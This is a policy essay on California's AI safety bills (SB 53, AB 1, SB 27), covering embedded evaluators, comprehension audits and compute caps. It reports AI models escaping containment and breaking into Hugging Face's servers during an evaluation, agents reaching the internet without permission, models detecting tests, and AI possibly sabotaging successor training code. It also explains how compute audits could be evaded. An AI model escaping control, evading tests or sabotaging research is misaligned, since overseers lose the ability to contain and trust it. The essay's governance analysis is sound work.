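On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, but others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

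OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Anthropic is right about this, because keeping a model in-house stops customers from misusing it, but the company can still give it access to code, chips and the training of its successors. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and was running it with fewer safeguards than a public product. OpenAI later found that the normal ChatGPT set-up could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

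Companies normally publish their test results when they release a model, and under an internal-only policy there would also be no release. Outsiders would depend on embedded evaluators, leaks and whatever the company chose to disclose. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. If a developer produced a new generation every four weeks, as in OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement, that model could have a successor by the time the analysis appeared.

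## California's disclosure law and the plan to put state evaluators inside AI companies

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. The law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is usually called by its bill number, SB 53. It covers internal models much more clearly than the EU's AI Act does, though it leaves nearly every decision about them to the developer. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, that would put state-assigned evaluators inside the companies and let officials order the companies to stop.

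### Why California started with disclosure

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He then asked a group of academics for a better approach, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify". Developers would disclose how they manage risks, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would help the state check those disclosures. One of the report's historical examples was tobacco companies, which knew from their own research that smoking was dangerous and hid it for decades.

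Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, reached a similar position. In 2024 he made a proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had supported the bill. Although they disagreed about how dangerous AI is, they agreed that the public should know what the companies know. They proposed that developers disclose dangerous new capabilities, publish their safety arguments and protect whistleblowers.

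Ball later advised on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how to implement SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure is a light burden on companies and produces evidence for better rules later. This is a good argument when there is time to use the evidence. Recombinant DNA rules improved this way over several years. The argument is weaker for a process that might speed up sharply within months, and *Trust but Verify* itself says that California still needs a response to recursive self-improvement.

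Critics object that disclosure cannot stop anything. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The group preferred a bill that New York's legislature had passed, which barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also thought SB 53 would be hard to keep up to date, because a state agency can recommend changes every year but only the legislature can make them.

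### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* noted before the law passed that very few models had reached it. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

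A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and protects its model weights. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. If the company makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. All frontier developers, large or not, must publish a report when they release a new model.

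A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models that stay in-house. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and the public doesn't see them. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

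Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only the state attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Without audits, the state has to rely on the developer's account unless an employee contradicts it.

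### What the first year showed

The law made some voluntary promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Before SB 53, this dispute would have been about company policy rather than the law. However, OpenAI had written the disputed sentence and could make the next version clearer or weaker.

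Other states copied the approach. Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Incident reporting worked less well. The summary of AB 1 in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, met the reporting threshold. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary accounts.

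This is because SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require an injury, a death or a catastrophe that has actually happened. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation. A prosecutor could argue that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, but a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree. A law meant to produce early warnings should not depend on the prosecutor winning that argument.

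### What AB 1 would change

In September 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked for advice on stationing evaluators in laboratories, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which appeared in November: safety standards set by the state, independent testing from training onwards, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. AB 1 includes much of this, but limits on the pace of research are mostly in a companion bill, SB 27.

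| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours, or one hour if there is imminent danger to life |
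| Outside evaluators | Not required | Assigned by the state to large developers |
| Power to make a company stop | None | Emergency orders from OES |

AB 1's lower threshold partly offsets improvements in training efficiency. If a fourfold improvement cut a model's training from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25, AB 1 would still cover the model but SB 53 would not. A second fourfold improvement would cut training to 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

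The new definition of a large developer is just as important for self-improving AI. A start-up that used its models only to build better ones, without releasing them, might have no revenue for years and so escape SB 53's main duties. But it could hardly do frontier research without spending $100 million, so the new definition would probably cover it.

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that AB 1 treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Under SB 53, a developer could decide that faster automated research was not a catastrophic risk because it could not see how the research would lead to 50 deaths in one incident. Under AB 1, it would have to assess the self-improvement itself. The effect of this change depends heavily on the definition of recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its successor "without human input".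 A company where one engineer approves changes in bulk could say that it falls outside this description.

Developers would have to assess and address such risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). This would close much of the gap that EU law leaves for a model that is never sold. But companies save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and staff could start using one before the final version exists. The assessment itself can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during the kind of test that a developer would run to comply with AB 1, so the state would also need rules for how companies conduct the tests.

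AB 1 would also count loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 as critical safety incidents. How much earlier officials would have heard about the Hugging Face break-in depends on when the 24-hour reporting period began. An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. If the period had begun then, OES would have known by early June, more than five weeks before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If it began only when OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 or 21 July, OES would have learned of it at about the same time as others did.

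The largest change is emergency orders, which OES could use to make a company contain an incident, hand over information about it, or suspend a model's training, use or release. Officials would have to act on partial evidence against a company that understands its systems far better than they do, and a mistaken order could interrupt a very expensive training run. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had a similar power but no guidance on when to use it. OES will need a written standard before the first emergency, such as a presumption that training stops if a company cannot show within a day where its model's copies are running.

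California Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring AB 1. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects that its technical problems will need fixing. He lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have praised it, though they were not speaking for their companies. The legislature could change any of these provisions, and a draft federal bill might override some of them.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

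Two companies have already let outsiders in voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

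OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both arrangements give outsiders far more access than they had a year ago, and they should produce better evidence than a published framework. But the companies chose the evaluators and wrote the terms. A right to redact can also keep a lot from the public, as it did in METR's heavily redacted October report on Anthropic. If an evaluator may publish a conclusion but not the reasons for it, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

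In *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reports on conflicts of interest among AI evaluators and on a letter in which more than 200 researchers and evaluators called for independence standards. Even an evaluator who takes no money from a company depends on it for access, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the agreement. Having the state assign evaluators would remove that threat. It would also differ from aviation, where Boeing employs the people who check its work for the FAA.

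Having the state assign evaluators would not create more experts, but two laws Newsom signed in September are meant to build up the profession. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The executive order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the application rules for certification and until December 2027 to set up the register. Those deadlines are late if some researchers are right that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027.

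The few people who understand both frontier models and regulation also move between government and the AI companies. Of the contributors to the Carnegie study, Ball has since joined OpenAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Michael Chen has joined OES. A regulator benefits from such experience, but an evaluator who hopes to work at a company soon may hesitate to embarrass it. California could require a gap of a year or two between the jobs, but this would put off some of the best candidates.

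### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator learns a lot by talking with staff, who know which tests looked odd and which warnings their managers ignored. Staff will talk less freely if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's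 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets evaluators in still has secrets to protect, and a well-meaning researcher could share too much. But OpenAI wrote the rules and ran the investigation, so outsiders have no independent finding. Whoever was right, other employees who are unsure what they may tell METR now have a strong reason to say less.

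SB 53 might not have protected the three researchers. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The employee must also report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone senior to them, or a colleague in a similar role with the power to investigate, and METR is none of these.

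The law's protection is fairly strong for the employees it does cover. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

AB 1 would strengthen these protections. If the state assigns evaluators to a company, it should protect employees who tell them about a danger as it protects those who tell the attorney general. It should also protect employees' ordinary answers to evaluators' questions, because an employee often can't know in advance whether a strange result is evidence of a catastrophic risk or just a bug.

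### What an evaluator can find out when AI writes the research

Evaluators can directly check who has permission to start a training run, where the computing power goes and whether the company's monitoring was switched on. They can also ask staff to shut down a group of agents and time how long it takes. Testing what a model can do is harder, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested. The hardest task is finding out whether the research itself is sound, for example whether an AI system has put a subtle flaw into the code that trains its successor.

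Until recently, an evaluator could put that last question to the person who wrote the code. Increasingly, a model writes the code, and the person responsible for it may not have read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper also points out that Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude "leads" includes work that a person supervises and approves, which the person can do without understanding the output. An evaluator who interviews such a person may learn only what the model told that person.

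The evaluator will probably have to use another AI system to read the code because there is so much of it. That system may have the same blind spots as the one that wrote the code, particularly if the same company trained both. Oversight red-teaming, a proposal that Bodkin and colleagues discuss, is one way to measure the problem. The company tells an AI system to sabotage research and counts how often its normal checks catch the sabotage. This is a good test of the checks, but it doesn't show whether any human still understands the work.

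### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and two colleagues propose testing that understanding directly, through audits that resemble a doctoral oral exam with the research team as the candidate. One of those colleagues, Gillian Hadfield, also advised California on its November recommendations.

The auditor picks a "contribution", such as a new training method or the conclusion of an experiment, which may consist of hundreds of separate changes. The auditor should pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review. The auditor studies the contribution without telling the team, then meets the team for perhaps 90 minutes, giving it too little notice to learn the material from scratch. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions. Someone on the team must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code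 and the process. The team must also show that it analysed its results carefully, but it does not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a gap, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its authority to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The audits are not supposed to affect anyone's performance review, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

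If a share p of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits find one 99% of the time. With a failure rate of 5%, 17 audits find one only 58% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore a good way to detect that a laboratory has largely stopped understanding its own work, but a poor way to catch a single act of sabotage. If a laboratory produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter and one contains a hidden flaw, the chance that 17 random audits include that contribution is 1.7%.

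Nobody has yet tried the audits at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues instead offer indirect evidence that human attention is falling behind, from code that 224 organisations published on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors who used AI roughly tripled the amount of code they submitted. On changes written with AI, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 level. About 80% of changes with no detected AI use still got a human review, but the figure fell below 30% for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk using automated tools. (Only about half of the changes from such accounts got a review even in 2024.)

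These numbers are less alarming than they first seem. Three times as much code with 36% as many comments per line comes to about the same total number of comments. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers were spreading the same attention over three times as much code rather than becoming lazier. Comments are also an imperfect sign of understanding, since clean code needs fewer of them, and public projects may differ from secret ones.

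Some researchers and start-ups want to remove people from oversight and have AI systems check one another. Bodkin and colleagues reply that human understanding should remain a requirement until someone shows that such checks are adequate. That seems right for now, though understanding a system doesn't guarantee its safety. Boeing's engineers understood how MCAS worked and still misjudged what would happen when it failed.

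The audits would also slow research. A laboratory that wanted to keep passing could not let its agents' work get far ahead of the people who have to explain it. In the feedback model, this lowers χ, the share of each gain carried into the next model. The slowdown is the main reason to expect companies to resist binding audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not stop anything.

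## California's proposed limit on computing power for AI research

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is intended to slow AI laboratories, which comprehension audits would do only as a side effect. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, the same day as AB 1. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. The bill does not yet give the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

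### What the bill requires

The main limits apply to "very large" frontier developers, which are companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Becker says these are the five fastest-moving laboratories, though he did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

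Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public reading of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms of it deserve more weight than their praise.

| Provision | What it would do | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Research cap | Limit the percentage of a developer's compute that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents | 1 April 2027 |
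| Waiting period | Bar a developer from using a new model for frontier research until a set time after the last change to its weights | 1 April 2027 |
| Further limits | Let the Office of Emergency Services (OES) limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety | July 2027 |
| Independent verification | Require outsiders to check the developer's reports | 1 October 2028 |

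Developers would also publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how much employees think AI speeds up their work, and how the company divides its compute among research, safety and customers.

OES would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. It could intervene if it found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). It would first have to consider less burdensome options, Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports. These conditions protect companies from arbitrary orders and give judges a basis for reviewing them. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was still very uncertain after weeks of work with unusual access, and a company could challenge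 almost any finding based on such uncertain evidence.

The April start date is also ambitious. The legislature begins work in earnest on 4 January, and California laws normally take effect the January after they pass. For the limits to start in April, legislators would have to pass the bill as an urgency measure, with a two-thirds vote in each house, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign it.

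### A percentage cap and a fixed cap

Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute and spends 60 on research. A 50% cap on research's share of compute forces it to cut research to 50. But if it adds 20 units to serve customers, its total rises to 120 and it can keep research at 60. If its total then doubles to 240, it can use 120 for research.

| The firm's situation | Total compute | Research allowed under a 50% cap | Research allowed under a fixed cap of 50 units |
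|---|---|---|---|
| When the law starts | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After adding 20 units for customers | 120 | 60 | 50 |
| After the total doubles | 240 | 120 | 50 |

By the last row, the firm is doing twice as much research as it did before the law, and it has complied throughout. OES could prevent this by lowering the percentage cap. Holding research at 50 units when the total is 240 would require a cap of about 21%.

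A fixed cap would not grow with the company, but the state would have to pick one number for companies of very different sizes, or a different number for each. The state would also need a reliable way to compare different kinds of chips. A percentage cap is easier to write into law and lets companies expand their services. But it limits only the share of its chips a company can use for AI research, so the amount of research can still grow as the company adds chips.

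A mild cap might not slow research much. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If a firm cuts research compute from 60% to 50% of its total compute and its labour stays the same, progress slows by about 8%. If AI agents do all the labour and must be cut by the same fraction, progress slows by 17%. Under the same two assumptions, a 15% cap would slow progress by 46% and 75% respectively.

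In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to make AI safe, so they present it as time for governments to agree on something more durable.

Tadepalli's own use of the model supports limiting compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips. Accounting for this lowers the estimate of AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. If that is right, a cap on compute would limit one of the main causes of the acceleration. The lower estimate depends on an assumption about how Anthropic allocates its chips, and outsiders cannot check that assumption without the kind of report SB 27 would require.

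### Waiting before a new model can do research

During the waiting period, a developer could still train the new model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve how the developer designs and trains frontier models. With a 60-day wait, a developer that finished a model on 1 June could start using it for research on 31 July. Further training would restart the wait, so a company would probably set aside an unchanged copy for its researchers.

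Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a reactor's control rod, and the company has committed to a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because, during the wait, researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

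A wait would matter more if generations became very short. In the earlier example of weekly generations, adding 60 days to each one would stretch the doubling time from twelve days to nearly four months, provided every gain had to pass through a model subject to the wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two limits, because a cap slows research at once, while a wait slows it mostly after AI has taken over the research. If they had to choose, they would lean slightly towards the cap, though they say they could easily change their minds.

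The waiting period has a large loophole, because customers could use the new model from the first day. A start-up could buy access and use the model for AI research that its developer was forbidden to do. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would then obtain the results, for example by licensing the start-up's methods or buying the company.

### Safety minimums and speed limits

OES could also require developers to devote a minimum share of compute to reducing risk. A company could meet this requirement without slowing capability research by diverting compute that serves its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models that choice. In one scenario, development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the chance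 to 51%. In a milder scenario, it fell from 25% to 14%. Both results were within one percentage point of those from the best policy tested that also cut capability research.

This is a real challenge to the idea that slowing research matters most, but it depends on safety research making good use of more compute. If the important safety problems need years of human thought, extra chips will help much less.

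A minimum share also gives companies a reason to call ordinary research "safety". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests countering this by requiring a company to devote perhaps 25% of its compute to safety and publish nearly all the code and results from that work. Competitors could then use anything that improved capabilities, so hiding valuable research there would be self-defeating. The paper also suggests reserving about 70% of compute for customers, leaving only about 5% for everything else.

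Mowshowitz reads the bill as potentially allowing limits on how fast capabilities advance, and even absolute limits on how far. A speed limit has a big advantage over a compute cap because it applies to the result, so a company could not evade it with a more efficient training method. But officials would need a trustworthy measure of capability, and they might not learn that a model exceeded the limit until the company had built it. The state would then have to order the company to stop using it.

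### What compute accounts can show

All these limits depend on knowing how a company uses its chips. The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could track this. It would log every job with the chips used, the hours, the person or agent responsible, and the code or model involved. It would then convert different chips into a common unit, such as one standard Nvidia chip, and classify each job using both AI and human review. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research, while 7% sits idle.

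Some jobs belong in two categories. A company may answer a customer's question and later train on the conversation, so Dean and Larsen would report that part of customer service separately. For research, they would count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This rule is sensible for a cap because otherwise a company could exempt a project by finding some safety benefit in it. However, a strict cap would then restrict some useful safety research.

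Deliberate relabelling is harder to catch. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects that the company classed as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute was mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% was mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise the project as mislabelled, which could be difficult. A study of why a model makes mistakes, for instance, could be safety research or the first step towards a better model.

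A developer can keep honest records and still report the wrong percentage, because SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has 50 chips of type A and 50 of type B. Both types do equally useful work, but the company counts twice as many operations for each B chip. If it runs research on the A chips and serves customers on the B chips, research accounts for 50 of every 150 operations. The company reports 33%, although half its real capacity goes to research. Lifland and colleagues point out that this favours developers with a wider mix of chips. The state could fix the problem by setting the conversion rates between chips itself.

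Undisclosed chips are the hardest problem, because an auditor can compare the logs only with chips in data centres it knows about. A developer could rent other chips from a small cloud company, use an overseas affiliate or pay another firm to run experiments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 puts duties only on developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also covered companies that supply compute. Requiring cloud companies to report their largest customers would give auditors a second set of records. The state would probably need help from foreign governments to check data centres abroad.

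Enforcing the waiting period requires the same records of computing use as enforcing the cap. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor cannot confirm that a company isn't using a new model for research without knowing what all the company's chips are running. The auditor would also have to check that staff were not using a competitor's new model instead.

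Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company that was trying to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, it would matter little under a 50% cap. Under a 15% cap, a company could use 21% of its compute for research, 40% more than the law allowed, so a stricter cap would require more accurate accounting.

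### How better algorithms loosen a cap

Even a perfect count of chips would miss improvements in how companies use them. Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If AI has since doubled the pace of these improvements, which is roughly what METR found for Anthropic's progress as a whole, the halving time would now be about four months.

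| Time since the cap began | What 50 units can do if efficiency doubles every 8 months | What 50 units can do if efficiency doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | The work of 84 | The work of 141 |
| 12 months | The work of 141 | The work of 400 |
| 24 months | The work of 400 | The work of 3,200 |

On the slower estimate, a fixed cap of 50 units would, after about two months, let the firm do more research than it originally did with 60. To cancel out the gains, OES would have to lower the cap by 23% every quarter on the slower estimate and 41% on the faster one. A percentage cap would need even larger cuts if the firm was also buying chips.

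A cap would probably loosen more slowly than these figures suggest. Epoch measured the compute needed to train language models up to 2023, and the compute needed for experiments may not fall at the same rate. Companies also need compute to discover better algorithms, so a strict cap would slow the improvements that weaken it. But it would not stop them, since companies could keep the methods they already had and find some new ones.

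The same improvements undermine the legal definitions. Models trained with less than 10^25 operations are exempt from the waiting period, and possibly from the cap. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, a developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations could train an equally good one below the threshold after about 19 months. If it halves every four months, that would take about nine. Lifland and colleagues think that a new model just under the threshold could already beat the older, larger models that a wait of several months would leave available. A company could then do its research with the smaller model and avoid the wait. They recommend removing or revising the exemption, which seems clearly right. A limit based on measured ability would be harder to apply, but it would not weaken as training becomes more efficient.

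The bill's other threshold has a similar flaw. A developer is "very large" if its research spending reaches $1 billion, but only spending on research with models above 10^25 operations counts. A company that moved its research to smaller models might fall outside the main limits.

SB 27 improves on a rule that only delays large training runs. Lifland argues that under such a rule, researchers would keep finding better methods and storing them up, and progress would leap when the government next approved a run. Spies could also steal the unused methods. SB 27 caps computing power for experiments as well as training, so it should reduce the build-up of unused methods.

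### Eighteen months without an audit

The cap would start in April 2027, but independent verification would not be required until October 2028. Lifland and colleagues say that the regulator would have no power to audit the reports itself in the meantime. For those 18 months, the state would enforce a percentage that each company calculated with its own method. The evaluators that AB 1 would place in the companies could help sooner if both bills pass and legislators give the evaluators access to the compute records. Becker says his office has not yet settled what independent evaluation would cost.

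Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. A court could order a company to comply and fine it for each day of each violation. The maximum daily fine per violation would be $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million a day would total $365 million a year, less than 1% of revenue, which a developer might pay to stay ahead of competitors. A rate of 0.1% would raise the fine to $50 million a day, which over a year would exceed a third of the company's revenue.

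The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems willing to use such powers. In November his office sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks. That case concerns harm to other companies' systems, whereas a violation of a compute cap might consist only of a few thousand mislabelled jobs.

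### Supporters and critics

Bonta is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the press conference that competition keeps companies from adopting even basic safety practices. A common limit would partly solve this problem, since a company that slowed down would know that its main rivals had to slow down too.

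Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports the bill, based on what he has heard, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will back it. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon supports some of its provisions but worries about using a fractional compute cap. One reason to share that worry is that a firm could raise its limit by adding customers. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but says he would not have a year ago, because he would have feared that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improvement may be too close to wait for something better.

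Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sceptical of pacing in general. He argues that nobody has settled what it means in practice, and that calling for it is much easier than defending any particular version. He still expects governments to try it, and warns that they will turn to a flawed version if nobody has prepared a good one. The specific limits in SB 27 address part of this criticism, but the key numbers are missing, so it is hard to say yet whether the law would be strong or weak.

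Another objection is that slowing American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slower American progress would slow them as well. Parrack's argument depends on export controls, which California has no say over, continuing to limit China's supply of chips.

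Microsoft instead recommends "graduated safeguards" on autonomous AI research, including recursive self-improvement, in a white paper that also calls for government testing of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, according to Newsweek. Graduated safeguards would presumably become stricter as AI systems did more of the research without people. They would address the danger more directly than a compute cap, since a laboratory where people understand every change is safer than one of the same size where nobody does. But they would require a good measure of autonomy, which is harder to get than a count of chips, even though a chip count misses a lot. If companies rated their own work, as Anthropic does, a company could avoid a stricter tier by defining AI-led work more narrowly.

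### Whether California may do this

Congress could block the bill before it took effect. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including SB 27, for three years after the act became law. If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, California could not enforce its cap until mid-2030, long after some of the bill's supporters expect full self-improvement to begin. But nobody has formally introduced the draft, and Congress could change its wording or add national limits.

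President Trump has also tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws they considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so to block SB 27 the government would have to persuade a judge that it conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute.

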